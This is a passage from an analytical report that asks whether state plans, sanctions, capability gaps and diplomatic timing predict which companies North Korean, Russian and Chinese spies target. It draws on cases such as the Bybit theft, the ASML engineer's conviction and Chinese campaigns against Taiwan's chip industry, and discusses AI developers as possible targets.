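However, the January campaign probably began before the speech. The warning's technical appendix links the attackers' web domains to one internet address from December 2023 to February 2024, and Kimsuky had stolen a software company's digital certificate in advance to make its program look genuine. The address may have served another operation first. Officials may also have known about the factory policy before Kim formalised it, and the hackers may already have been working towards it. But a South Korean builder who read the speech the day Kim gave it would have had little or no time to prepare.

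The authorities also called it unusual for two of the bureau's groups to concentrate on one field at the same time for the same policy goal. Even the agencies that most emphasize the link between Kim's speeches and hacking don't seem to think a speech normally leads several groups to target the same industry.

### Whoever has the money

The MSMT's member governments attribute to North Korea at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency thefts in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The US State Department later put the total for 2025 above $2 billion. According to the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*, North Korean hackers stole about $621 million in the first months of 2026, including $291 million from one service, KelpDAO.

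A few huge thefts dominate these totals. The same report attributes 79 thefts worth $2.06 billion to North Korea, of which $1.5 billion came from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The other 78 thefts averaged about $7 million each. North Korea accounted for 12 per cent of the incidents but about 60 per cent of the value stolen, which suggests that its hackers are good at finding large sums.

Stolen money is easier to use than a stolen engine design, which is useful only to someone who can build engines. North Korean hackers move stolen cryptocurrency through a series of online services and then sell it for ordinary currency, often to traders in China. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) found that North Korea had used at least 15 Chinese banks to launder the proceeds of theft and IT work. Sometimes officials use cryptocurrency without converting it. They have used stablecoins,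 whose value is tied to an ordinary currency, in deals for military equipment and for copper, which is used in munitions.

The risk of these thefts therefore depends mostly on how much an intruder could transfer before anyone noticed and how easily the owner could get it back, and very little on the technology a company makes. North Korean hackers took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. After early successes against banks, the bureau formed a specialised team to steal cryptocurrency. Andariel has also extorted money from American hospitals by locking their computers, which works because a hospital needs its patient records back quickly. The agencies that investigated Andariel say the ransoms pay for its spying, and that it has sometimes extorted and spied on the same victim.

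A large exchange can still be a priority target, since the state has decided that it needs money and its hackers will come back for more. That need was foreseeable. Furukawa pointed out in 2021 that Kim's plan would require considerable funding, which North Korea was unlikely to have. But a reader could not have predicted from the plan that Bybit would be a target.

North Korea also earns money by placing IT workers in remote jobs under false identities. MSMT reports that it sent teams of these workers to at least eight countries in 2024 and 2025, and that 1,000 to 1,500 workers were in China. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) notes that they typically earn $3,500 to $10,000 a month. At those rates, the workers in China would bring in roughly $40 million to $180 million a year, far less than the cryptocurrency thefts.

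North Korean IT workers look for well-paid remote jobs with employers who do few checks. After American prosecutors began to pursue them, many turned to small and medium-sized IT firms in Europe. Some have also taken a direct part in cryptocurrency thefts, according to 38 North.

### What North Korea wants from AI

After watching a test of AI-equipped attack drones in March 2025, Kim said that unmanned equipment and AI "should be top-prioritized" in modernising the armed forces, according to Reuters' *North Korea leader Kim Jong Un touts AI suicide drones, early-warning aircraft*. The 2026 plan includes drones, which suggests that unmanned equipment and AI are still his top priority.

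Developers whose software helps drones navigate or recognise targets therefore have the most reason to worry. Their training images could be as useful to North Korea as their models. A general-purpose language model fits Kim's stated needs less well. By January 2024 North Korean hackers were using generative AI to look for targets and techniques, according to the NIS. North Korean IT workers also use AI-generated faces in their job profiles. Both groups can do this with public services or models whose weights anyone can download, so they have little reason to steal weights for it. A model much better at finding software flaws than anything freely available would be more tempting.

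Model weights are also hard to turn into cash. A thief would have to find a secret buyer who could run the model, and the price would fall as newer models came out. Salaries from AI companies are easier to collect. MSMT reports that North Koreans on freelance platforms advertise AI expertise along with blockchain skills. Any developer that hires remote contractors with little vetting could attract them, even if Pyongyang has no interest in its models.

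In June 2025, US prosecutors described a North Korean remote-work scheme that had given someone overseas access to the files of a Californian defence contractor developing AI-powered equipment, including export-controlled technical data. The case fits Kim's interest in military AI, but the scheme had placed workers at more than 100 American companies, so one of them could have been an AI contractor by chance.

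Wages alone are a less convincing explanation for some applications in Europe. CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker* describes North Koreans applying to defence contractors and government-related organisations. These employers usually check applicants more carefully than ordinary software firms do, so someone who only wanted a salary could find one more easily elsewhere.

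An employer probably can't tell from an application whether the person wants wages or technology, and someone hired for the wages may also copy files later. MSMT advises companies to verify every detail that remote workers give about their identity and to avoid giving them access to proprietary information, which for an AI developer would include its weights and training code.

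## Does Russian technology espionage follow sanctions and import substitution?

The most precise public list of what Russia needs is the Common High Priority List, which the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan drew up so that exporters would know which goods to watch most closely. Western states had restricted some technology exports to Russia in 2014, after it annexed Crimea, and many more after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Ukrainian investigators then took apart Russian missiles and drones and recorded the foreign parts inside, and the list was based on such findings. By February 2024 it had 50 customs codes in four tiers.

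| Tier | Goods | Reason for listing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits | Russian guided weapons depend on them, Russia can't make them, and few companies elsewhere can |
| 2 | Other electronics, such as communications and navigation equipment | Russia can make some but prefers foreign versions |
| 3 | Further electronic components; bearings and optical parts | Russian weapons contain them, but many companies make them |
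| 4 | Equipment for making and testing electronics; computer-controlled machine tools | Russian factories need them to produce weapons and components |

The stated reason for tier 1 is close to the definition of a capability gap. But the tier's four customs codes cover practically every chip, so they identify an industry rather than a company. The list also records what Russia has already managed to get, because parts it wanted but never obtained won't be found in a crashed missile.

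In April 2022, the Russian press reported that the government had drafted an import-substitution plan for microelectronics, which aimed to produce 28-nanometre chips by 2030. "28-nanometre" is a label for a generation of chip technology that the leading foreign factories had reached in about 2011.

The sanctions list should be the better predictor of smuggling, and the import-substitution plan the better predictor of theft. A missile factory that has run out of chips needs thousands of finished chips, and a stolen design won't help it this year. A government that wants its own chip factory needs manuals, production recipes and people who know how to use them.

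### Buying through middlemen

Dutch courts have dealt with several smugglers. In October 2023 a Dutch court sentenced a Russian businessman to 18 months for exporting computer chips and other electronics to Russia's arms industry, according to AP News' *Netherlands* (2023). Another man had sold computer equipment to two Russian companies before 2022. After his customs agent told him that the goods had come under sanctions, he sent them to the customers' affiliates in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan but kept corresponding with the Russian companies, according to Duane Morris' *Netherlands*, a law firm note. A third exporter was sentenced to 32 months for sending more than 460 aircraft parts to Russian airlines. A false paper trail ran through Serbia, Turkey and Tajikistan, but internal documents named the Russian customers, according to the firm's note on that case.

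None of these men had to break into a network, because the goods were for sale. Their cases match the sanctions perfectly, but only because the exports would have been legal without the sanctions, so counting such convictions can't show that sanctions predict what Russia wants.

Trade figures are better evidence, because they could have shown trade in unlisted goods growing just as fast. In the Centrum Balticum briefing, the Finnish researcher Mäkinen reports that Finland's exports to Central Asia have grown since the invasion, and that most of the growth was in goods that Finns may not export to Russia. Some of those goods may have stayed in Central Asia, but it is hard to explain why demand there would suddenly rise for exactly the goods Russia can't buy unless others went on to Russia.

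The Dutch military intelligence service, MIVD, writes in its *Openbaar jaarverslag 2025* (2026) that Russian intelligence agencies play an important role in acquiring technology and dual-use goods for the defence industry. It names the United Arab Emirates, Turkey, Kazakhstan and China among the countries through which Russia and Iran divert goods. Mäkinen reports that procurement networks in China, India and Turkey have included companies linked to Russian intelligence.

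Counts of espionage convictions can leave out people who illicitly export technology, even when the alleged customer is an intelligence agency. Swedish prosecutors accused a Russian-born businessman of spending nearly a decade acquiring technology, mainly electronics suitable for nuclear weapons research, for Russia's arms industry and its military intelligence agency, the GRU. In 2023 a Stockholm court found that he had illicitly exported Western technology to Russia but had not committed espionage, because he had not set out to collect secrets about the security of Sweden or the United States.

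Sometimes Russia can fill a gap without a Western supplier. MIVD describes a space industry that has struggled to get advanced Western components since 2014 and has lost skilled staff to other countries, so the army lacks enough reconnaissance satellites to find command posts and supply centres far behind the front. Russia has turned to Chinese companies, which sell it finished satellites and satellite images as well as chips. Anyone looking only for capability gaps would have spotted the satellite shortage and might have warned European satellite makers.

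### The engineer from ASML and NXP

German Aksenov, a Russian engineer who had worked at ASML and NXP, passed on knowledge rather than goods. The two companies are among the most important in the Dutch chip industry. ASML makes the machines that print chips, and NXP makes chips. NXP was of obvious interest to Russia. Its chips have turned up several times in Russian weapons used in Ukraine, according to Computable's *ASML opnieuw dupe van bedrijfsspionage* (2024).

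The Dutch newspaper NRC reconstructed Aksenov's career before the verdict. In 2015 he joined Mapper, a start-up in Delft working on a new way to print chips. The Russian state investor Rusnano had put money into Mapper in 2012, and in return Mapper built a factory in Moscow. When Mapper went bankrupt in 2018, the Dutch government, under pressure from the Pentagon, insisted that ASML take over what was left of the company, to keep the technology out of Russian or Chinese hands. ASML hired more than a hundred of Mapper's engineers, including Aksenov and about ten other Russians.

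On 16 and 17 December 2020, Aksenov downloaded ASML documents that he didn't need for his work. The company's monitoring system logged the downloads but raised no alarm. ASML let his contract end after 2021, and he started at NXP the following year. In May 2022 he asked for a quote on a second-hand machine that deposits thin layers on chips, first for delivery to Germany and then to Israel, but he never received it. The police arrested him in August 2024 after a report from the AIVD, the Dutch civilian intelligence service.

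Dutch prosecutors accused a Russian former ASML worker of selling manuals and technical documents from ASML, NXP and Mapper to Russian contacts. They said he had carried USB sticks to Moscow and received €40,000 in cash, according to NL Times' *Dutch prosecutors seek 4-year prison term for Russian ex-ASML worker* (2025). Computable wrote from the trial that the AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service, had reported he was in contact with a Russian intelligence employee. Press accounts disagree about which agency. NRC named the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, while The Moscow Times' *Dutch court sentences Russian to 3 years for sharing microchip technology* (2025) named the FSB, its security service.

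The Rotterdam District Court accepted only part of this in July 2025. It convicted Aksenov of computer intrusion and of illegally providing technical assistance to Russia, according to Reuters' *Former ASML employee gets jail sentence for leaking tech files* (2025). He shared files on chip manufacture through Google Drive and Telegram between January 2023 and August 2024, according to the judgment as translated in Duane Morris' *Netherlands* (2025). The files included information on setting up a production line, and he told the court, "Yes, I gave advice," according to Euronews' *Dutch court convicts man for sharing sensitive knowledge from tech giant ASML* (2025). The court acquitted him of taking USB sticks to Russia and of receiving payment. It sentenced him to three years in prison rather than the four prosecutors sought, partly because there was no evidence of payment.

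The man was convicted of intrusion for using his employers' systems without permission for more than four years, according to Bulin's *A man who shared technological information with Russians was convicted*. A researcher counting hacking convictions could therefore record the case as a Russian hack of ASML, although the intruder worked there.

Investigators found 105 ASML documents on his devices, but none was a blueprint for a machine. Specialists told NRC that the information he passed on was fairly generic, even where the companies had marked it confidential. The court held that this didn't matter, because outdated information can be very valuable to a country that knows much less. Protecting only the newest technology would have left these files exposed.

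Import substitution predicted the technology quite well. According to his former wife, Aksenov was in contact with Russian scientists in late 2023 about building a factory for 28-nanometre chips, the same generation as in the draft plan of April 2022. The dates fit less well, because he made the suspicious downloads more than a year before the invasion. Neither the 2022 sanctions nor the draft plan could have prompted those downloads, though they may help explain why he was sharing the files by January 2023.

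The verdict also doesn't establish whether anyone in Moscow gave him orders. Prosecutors used sanctions law, which required them to show that he had helped someone in Russia, but not that he had worked for a spy agency. They could have used export controls instead, and a lawyer quoted by WorldECR (2025) thought they had probably chosen sanctions law for technical reasons. The Netherlands didn't widen its espionage law until May 2025, after his arrest. If he was following instructions, ASML and NXP were priority targets. But he may equally have been a frustrated employee who took what he could reach and looked for someone who wanted it.

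### The same interests before 2022

Six days before Aksenov's downloads, the AIVD announced the expulsion of two SVR officers at the Russian embassy in The Hague. One had built a network of people who worked or had worked in Dutch high-tech companies, and paid some of them for information. His interests included AI, semiconductors and nanotechnology, according to AIVD (2020). No public evidence connects him with Aksenov. In Germany, the police arrested a Russian researcher in June 2021 for passing information on aerospace, particularly rockets, to the SVR. A court gave him a one-year suspended sentence in 2022.

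Mäkinen writes that the key targets of Russian intelligence are sectors under Western sanctions, such as defence, aerospace and microelectronics. That is true of these cases, but the officers were interested in the same sectors before the sanctions of 2022, and the Soviet VPK was ordering Western electronics in the 1970s. Western governments restricted these technologies because armies need them, and Russian spies want them for the same reason. The spies' targets would probably match the sanctioned sectors even if no government had published a list.

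The sanctions may have changed how Russia gets technology more than which technology it wants. Sweden's security service judged in 2024 that export restrictions had limited Russia's access to advanced products just as its industry urgently needed them. Much of the business and academic cooperation through which Russians learned openly about Western technology has ended. European governments have also expelled hundreds of Russian intelligence officers since 2022, which makes it harder to build a network like the one in The Hague. Mäkinen reports that Finland's security service sees a shift towards hacking, so hackers may now target some technology that Russia used to get from people.

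### What the hackers look for

So far, though, most of the Russian hacking that governments describe is related to the war in Ukraine. In reports published in April 2026, AIVD (2026) and MIVD cite information about support for Ukraine as an example of what Russian hackers look for in Western government networks. In 2025 a Russian group tried to get into large numbers of Signal and WhatsApp accounts belonging to senior officials, soldiers and civil servants around the world, and it succeeded with several Dutch government employees. The Russian army also uses hacked information, including the locations and movements of Ukrainian troops, in its operations.

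GRU hackers spent more than two years spying on defence, logistics and IT companies that were helping Ukraine, according to a joint statement by eleven Western countries in 2025. They also got into cameras near Ukraine's borders to watch aid shipments. Haulage companies have little know-how that Russian industry could use, so no import-substitution plan would have helped predict that they would be targets. A public list of the companies carrying aid to Ukraine would have been far more useful for predicting this.

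The best evidence that sanctions attract hackers concerns a group the Dutch intelligence services call LAUNDRY BEAR. When the services exposed it in May 2025, they said it had attacked companies making advanced technology that sanctions kept from Russia, but they didn't say how many. In their 2026 reports, they say it usually targets organisations relevant to the war, such as NATO defence ministries, military units and defence suppliers. The group could attack a supplier because of sanctions, to get designs that Russia might copy, or because of the war, to get delivery schedules for the Russian army. Investigators would need to know which files the hackers took before they could identify the motive.

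Even this group doesn't always choose its victims for what they know about the war. It stole the work contact details of Dutch police officers, and the AIVD thinks the police were an opportunistic target.

### Does AI fit either pattern?

Russia adopted a national AI strategy in 2019 and revised it in February 2024. The revised version lists a shortage of computing power among the country's problems and calls for supercomputing capacity to grow more than tenfold by 2030. That requires hardware, which Russia can buy through middlemen. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped about $300 million worth of Dell servers built for AI to Russia. The strategy therefore gives more reason to worry about server dealers than about AI laboratories.

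No government or major security firm appears to have publicly blamed Russia for breaking into an AI laboratory to steal its models. The nearest well-known case involves Microsoft, which trains AI models among many other things. In January 2024 it disclosed that SVR hackers had read the emails of senior managers and of security and legal staff. The hackers were at first looking for what Microsoft knew about them, and later reached some of its source code. Microsoft didn't report any theft of AI models.

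The SVR officer in The Hague is better evidence of Russian interest in AI, and he worked through paid sources. An AI developer in a country like the Netherlands therefore has reason to consider that Russia may try to recruit its staff as well as hack its systems. Russia has less need to steal an ordinary language model, because Sberbank and Yandex train their own and anyone can download capable foreign ones.

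Military AI used in Ukraine fits both patterns. Helsing, a German company, supplies Ukraine with attack drones that use AI to find and follow their targets. Russian engineers could copy this software for their own drones, and the Russian army could use it to learn how to hide from Ukraine's drones. Helsing would also know how many drones Ukraine was getting and when. Taking on this kind of work probably makes a national AI developer more interesting to Russian intelligence than anything in Russia's AI strategy would. That interest may change if the war ends. The AIVD and MIVD expect that Russian hackers now busy with sabotage in Ukraine could then turn to other European countries, but the timing can't be predicted from sanctions lists or industrial plans.

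## Does anything predict targets better than the published plan?

The war in Ukraine has predicted the targets of Russian hacking better than import substitution has. Other factors may also predict China's targets better than its published plans do. Chinese spies may prefer countries whose industries resemble China's. They may go after whatever China can't make or other countries refuse to sell it. Or they may break in wherever a newly found software flaw lets them, and try hardest just before a visit or a negotiation.

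### Stealing from a peer

Akoto compared pairs of countries around the world and found that the further apart two countries were in the complexity of their products, the less likely they were to attempt economic cyber espionage against each other. Complexity is high for a country that makes many things few others can. One might instead expect countries with little advanced industry to do most of the stealing, since they lack the most.

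In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Secret Cyber Wars*, Akoto explains that a country gains most by stealing from its peers. A close competitor can use stolen solar panel designs at once because it already has factories and skilled workers, while a country without them can do little with the designs. Akoto therefore advises the United States to expect economic spying from France, Germany and Britain as well as from China and Russia.

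That advice has some history behind it. Kao and Tadepalli recount that the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 arose from worries about France, which wanted its own computer industry and was suspected of spying to get it. But similarity alone can't explain why most of their cases benefited China, since several other countries have industries at least as similar to America's.

Yoo and Lee (2026), in *An Unexpected Link between Export Sanctions and Cyberespionage*, tested several explanations together using more than 700,000 observations from 2001 to 2020. Each observation recorded how often one country spied on another by hacking in a given year. In their main model, a one-point wider difference in economic complexity went with 26 per cent fewer incidents, but the margin of error ran from 53 per cent fewer to 16 per cent more. The effect was statistically clear in only one of their six models,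 which used a database that also included hackers without state backing.

Political rivalry mattered far more. Yoo and Lee found about 140 times as many incidents between strategic rivals as between otherwise similar pairs, and about 30 times as many when they left out pairs with little to do with each other. However, their count includes break-ins at foreign ministries, while Akoto studied economic espionage, so similarity may matter more to a spy choosing companies than to one choosing governments.

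Akoto's earlier work on trade seems to conflict with the later finding. *International trade and cyber conflict* (Akoto, 2021) found more state cyber attacks between countries that exchanged different kinds of goods, such as aircraft for clothes, and fewer between those that exchanged similar goods, such as cars for cars. Countries that sell each other cars have similar industries, so by the 2024 argument they should spy on each other more. Both papers could be right, because the earlier one covers cyber attacks in general. Countries can also make similar products without trading them, and perhaps those that do trade them are friendlier. Akoto's newest study, summarised by American University (2026), finds that technical capability predicts which states hack persistently, while openness to trade does not reliably do so.

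All these studies compare countries. They may help a ministry judge which countries' spies to worry about, but they can't help it decide whether to protect a chip designer or a drug company first.

### What China still can't make

An analyst looking for capability gaps can at least compare industries. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission judged in November 2025 that China had met most of its Made in China 2025 goals in electric vehicles, electrical equipment, ships, space equipment, and biopharma and medical devices. China had fallen short in aviation, where its C919 airliner reached its first customer in 2023, three years after the plan's date for an aircraft of that size. Chinese firms supplied only 16 per cent of the country's chipmaking equipment in 2024, against a goal of 50 per cent by 2020. New materials also lagged, although the Commission found progress hard to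 measure in such a broad category.

If gaps attract spies, cases should be most common in those industries. Kao and Tadepalli's list of industries that spies targeted more than once allows a rough check. Chips, aircraft and aircraft engines account for 14 of its 56 incidents. Counting plastics, paints and industrial chemicals as "new materials" brings the total to 27, nearly half. Cars, drugs and electromedical equipment, where the Commission thinks China has done well, account for nine.

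That is weaker support for the gap explanation than it seems, because the cases go back to the 1990s, when China lagged in nearly everything. Earlier thefts also partly determined which gaps existed in 2025. If spies stole from every industry equally but succeeded only in some, the remaining gaps would be those that theft had failed to close. Kao and Tadepalli found that in industries where thieves had hit American companies, Chinese exports fell at first and later recovered, with no net gain over ten years. Theft may therefore often leave both the gap and the reason to steal in place.

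Machine tools are missing from the list, but it covers thefts from American companies, so it would miss most attempts to steal from the industry's leaders. The Japanese firms Fanuc and Mitsubishi and Germany's Siemens hold 69 per cent of China's market for computer-controlled machine tools.

Chinese farms can buy most foreign farm machinery, so there is less need to steal the designs. Nationality doesn't explain the absence of farm machinery from the targets, because foreign brands hold about 80 per cent of the high-end market in China and one of the world's largest makers, John Deere, is American. Sometimes a Chinese company can buy the whole manufacturer. China met its goal of having one of the world's top five robotics companies after the conglomerate Midea acquired Germany's Kuka in 2016. Other companies hire people with the expertise they need. MERICS reports that China's largest chipmaker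 recruited engineers from Taiwan's TSMC on a large scale by at least doubling their pay.

A better test would be whether theft falls in an industry once China takes the lead. Electric vehicles would be a good case, since Chinese brands' share of the European Union's market grew more than eightfold between 2019 and 2023. None of the published collections appears to break down cases by year and industry in enough detail to show whether theft fell. Chinese spies have less reason to steal a foreign car design than they had in 2015, but a leading exporter still has reason to find out what tariffs other governments are planning.

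Even a sector that counts as a success can contain gaps. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* finds China still highly dependent on foreign companies for some medicines. A maker of advanced drugs that looked only at its sector's score might wrongly conclude that it was safe from spying.

### Does a ban lead to theft?

Akoto argues in *Blocking Exports and Raising Tariffs is a Bad Defense Against Cyber Espionage* that cutting trade with China will probably make its intelligence agencies work harder to steal what Chinese companies can no longer buy. The examples are South Africa, which covertly obtained nuclear weapons technology under sanctions in the 1980s, and Israel, which secretly sought military technology during the arms embargoes of the 1960s. Both cases fit the argument, but they don't show how often embargoed countries turn to secret methods.

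In a broader test, Yoo and Lee estimate that a country under export sanctions carried out about 153 per cent more cyber espionage against the country that imposed them than it otherwise would have. The margin of error runs from about 20 per cent more to over 400 per cent more.

Governments may also restrict exports to a country because it spies on them. To allow for this, Yoo and Lee first estimated which countries would face sanctions, using earlier sanctions, voting at the United Nations and dependence on trade. They found no sign that reverse causation had distorted the result. But the check works only if these factors have no separate effect on spying, and countries that vote against each other probably spy on each other more even without sanctions.

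The model is least informative about China. The sanctions database lists China as a target of American export sanctions only from 2017, so for 16 of the 20 years the model treats China as unsanctioned when it spied on the United States. Some controls were much older. MERICS describes a 2005 campaign, Titan Rain, whose hackers sought technology that Britain and the United States restricted from export to China. Yoo and Lee link the changes in Chinese hacking after 2017 to the new American controls, but CSIS found that the hacking had already picked up again before then.

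*Phish and Chips*, a more recent report by the security firm Proofpoint, describes how three Chinese groups sent carefully written emails to people in and around Taiwan's chip industry between March and June 2025. Proofpoint had previously seen only sporadic attempts on the industry. One group posed as a graduate student looking for a job. Another returned to a company it had already tried in November 2024, which is one sign of a priority target. The groups targeted about 15 to 20 organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025), and Proofpoint knew of no successful break-in.

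Proofpoint attributed the campaigns to both the five-year plans and export controls. Chips had been in the plans for about a decade, so the plans alone don't explain why activity rose in 2025. The United States introduced broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, which is closer to the rise but still more than two years before it. Proofpoint sees only part of the world's email, so the groups may have been trying other routes before 2025.

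Some reporting also covers the instructions themselves. *China's Spy Agency Ran a Secret Two-Year Campaign* (Faisal, 2026) describes a New York Times investigation, which reported that China's Ministry of State Security has spent at least two years helping Chinese companies obtain advanced AI chips and collecting intelligence on the chip industry. A team reports directly to the minister. The newspaper relied on serving and former security officials from Asia, the United States and Europe, some of whose governments support the controls. If the officials are right, the ban gave the spy agency the job of meeting a need, as the embargo on computers had done in the Soviet Union. However, much of that job is obtaining finished chips, as Russia does through middlemen, and it need not involve breaking into a chip company.

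East German records show the same link in more detail. Glitz and Meyersson describe the country's industrial espionage as largely a response to the Western embargo. In November 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, an optics and electronics company, sent the Stasi a numbered application for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. In 1988 informants delivered chip technology that met part of the request.

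But a ban can also lead to domestic substitutes. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) covers a report which found that Chinese companies had benefited from the American restrictions. In a small example from the Commission, Chinese manufacturers took over the market for cotton pickers when the United States restricted dealings with organisations that use Uyghur forced labour in Xinjiang, China's main cotton region. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, also made an advanced phone chip for Huawei with older foreign machines that the controls did not cover. A defender who expected a wave of theft after every ban would raise many false alarms.

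### Open doors and official visits

Plans, gaps and bans change slowly, but a software flaw can suddenly put thousands of organisations at risk. In 2021 Western governments blamed China's Ministry of State Security for break-ins through Microsoft's Exchange email software. The hackers took information from several industries and installed more malware so that they could return. As with Andariel's break-ins, a company's exposure depended largely on how soon it patched its software.

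China's government may learn of such flaws early. A 2021 law requires companies operating in China to report them to the authorities within two days, which is often too little time to fix them. According to MERICS, Microsoft thinks the law has probably contributed to Chinese hackers' growing use of flaws unknown to the software's makers. The law doesn't help predict which sector will be targeted next, but it gives users of widely used software reason to expect attacks before a fix exists.

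Ease of entry is also a poor predictor of what happens after the break-in. Proofpoint watched one of the groups interested in Taiwanese chips use a crude program to look around a victim's network. The group installed a longer-lasting tool only if the victim seemed worthwhile.

The diplomatic calendar gives a little more warning. MERICS reports that Chinese scanning of networks in Alaska rose sharply in 2018, just before a trade delegation from the state went to China. It found similar activity before other visits and before talks on mergers and acquisitions. *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a Chinese group posed as American policy experts and invited AI specialists at universities, think tanks and law firms to contribute to a fictitious Senate report on AI export controls. Someone following the debate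 over export controls might have expected law firms to be targeted, even though no industrial plan would have listed them.

Intrusions can also precede meetings by coincidence. If a government meets Chinese officials every month, an intrusion on a random day has nearly an even chance of falling in the two weeks before a meeting. Alaska is a better example because its delegations to China are rare. But the hackers there were only scanning for ways into networks, which doesn't show that they stole anything.

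### Where the forecasts disagree

These explanations often point to the same companies, so the most useful cases are those where they differ. Solar panels were in China's 12th five-year plan under "new energy", but Chinese industry had already mastered them. AI was not among the ten sectors of Made in China 2025, as Rhodium Group notes, although the plan did cover the chips that AI runs on. The table shows what each explanation would have suggested about two known victims.

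| Basis of the forecast | SolarWorld, hacked in 2012 | Google, whose AI secrets Linwei Ding took |
|---|---|---|
| Published plan | Likely target | Unlikely, if the reader used only Made in China 2025 |
| Similar industries | Likely: both countries made panels | Likely: both had large AI companies |
| Capability gap | Unlikely: factories in China made 40% of the world's solar cells in 2008 | Likely: few companies could design such chips |
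| Denial of access | Unlikely: panels were on open sale | Likely: the US barred exports of advanced chips from 2022 |
| Diplomatic calendar | Likely: a trade dispute was under way | No forecast |

The hackers who broke into SolarWorld took legal correspondence as well as designs, and China's solar industry was already large by then. MERICS classes the break-in as support for Chinese companies in trade negotiations. Akoto instead presents it as China stealing designs to build up its solar industry, as a published plan would suggest. Similarity and timing explain the break-in better than the gap does. If SolarWorld had relied on the plan, it would have known its sector was a target but guarded its laboratory more closely than its lawyers' email.

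Google's case suggests that the gap and the ban predict targets better than the plan. The US government still considers the theft important. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that it imposed sanctions on five entities linked to Ding in October 2026. But Ding was an employee with access to the files, so opportunity also explains a good deal. And the forecast from the plan fails only if it relies on Made in China 2025 alone, because the 14th five-year plan, in force from 2021, named AI. It is hard to think of a valuable technology that China can't obtain and that appears in none of its plans. The plans therefore seldom leave out a likely target, and much more often include things nobody needs to steal.

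### What is left for the plan to add

No published study appears to have tested China's plans against similarity, gaps, bans and timing together. Yoo and Lee come closest, but their model doesn't measure a government's stated priorities. Any estimate of how much the plans improve prediction is therefore an inference from cases.

East Germany is the best hint that a government's priorities matter even when the productivity gap is known. Glitz and Meyersson could assign 151,627 pieces of stolen information to at least one industry, and 100,279 of them concerned electronics, computers and office machines. West German workers in that industry produced about seven times as much as East German ones. Metalworking was almost as far behind, yet it received less than a quarter as much information. The energy and water industry received over 23,000 pieces, although its East German workers were no less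 productive than West German ones. This may be because East Germany's leaders had decided in the 1970s to make the country a world leader in computer technology, and put a lot of money into chips. Western electronics companies may also have produced more documents, or the Stasi may have had better informants there.

Memory chips suggest how this might work in China. Chinese industry had lacked DRAM for years before 2016, so the gap alone gave Micron little reason to expect trouble in any particular year. The government's announcement in 2016 gave it more reason, because the plan was new and specific and a particular Chinese company would now need the know-how.

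Most headings in the plans are broad and repeated from earlier plans. A defender who already knows that China can't make the most advanced chips, and that other governments won't let it buy them, should hardly change the forecast because another five-year plan lists "semiconductors". The plan's details are more useful because no government tries to close every technological gap at once, and the details suggest which ones China will choose. For example, the 15th plan still names high-precision ball screws, so their makers in Japan and Europe are probably at greater risk than a list of American cases would suggest.

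## Have AI developers been targeted as the plans would suggest?

AI was not among the ten sectors of Made in China 2025, but Beijing soon gave it plans of its own. The *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* of May 2016, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), made AI part of a wider campaign to bring the internet into more industries.

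The State Council's plan, released on 20 July 2017, was far more ambitious. It aimed to make China "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, in the wording of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). China's core AI industry was to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to more than 1 trillion in 2030. The State Council considered China a world leader in recognising speech and images, but acknowledged that the country had far too few leading AI specialists and lacked major original results in areas including core algorithms and high-end chips.

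A reader looking for capability gaps could have concluded that designers of AI chips were at more risk than makers of face-recognition software. That forecast was reasonable, but it covered a great many companies and universities. The reader also could not have singled out chatbot developers, because OpenAI did not release its first GPT model until the following year.

China's 14th five-year plan, adopted in March 2021, called for advances in seven frontier fields, and CSET lists AI first among them. Strider's *Pekingology* used the same list to predict that organisations with valuable intellectual property in those fields would get extra attention from China's talent recruitment and technology acquisition programmes. Strider sells intelligence on such threats.

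AI takes up much more of the 15th plan, for 2026 to 2030. Its draft mentioned AI more than 50 times, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence*. The adopted text includes promises of "high-performance AI chips", more efficient ways to train and run models, and work on "pathways towards general AI". DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) notes that this is the first five-year plan since the current kind of AI became popular and since the United States and its partners restricted exports of advanced chips. Many researchers noticed that the plan had a new confidence, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). But the number of mentions is less useful to a defender than the fact that chips were a weakness in 2017 and are still a goal in 2026.

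### What Chinese buyers asked for

Fedasiuk and colleagues found AI keywords in 171 (27 per cent) of the 642 foreign projects that China's science diplomats reported to Beijing between 2015 and 2020. Some of these 171 projects had little in common with the work of a modern AI developer. They included a wearable voice recorder that detects emotions in speech and an Israeli firm's laser sensors for self-driving vehicles.

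The share was higher at government-sponsored laboratories, where 41 per cent of only about 80 projects involved AI or "intelligent" equipment, a slightly broader category than AI alone. One of the laboratories was South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. Fewer than 12 per cent of all 642 projects were in the United States. Chinese officials were therefore interested in publicly funded AI research in middle powers several years before governments there began choosing companies to build national language models.

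But the diplomats were looking for willing partners. The published figures also don't break the AI projects down by year, so they can't show whether interest rose after July 2017.

The Chinese armed forces also publish their own requests. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. The military wanted software to help commanders make decisions, better ways to detect American ships and submarines, systems that recognise people by their faces or their walk, and tools for making and spotting fake videos. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the 15th plan also gives priority to AI and to unmanned and autonomous systems.

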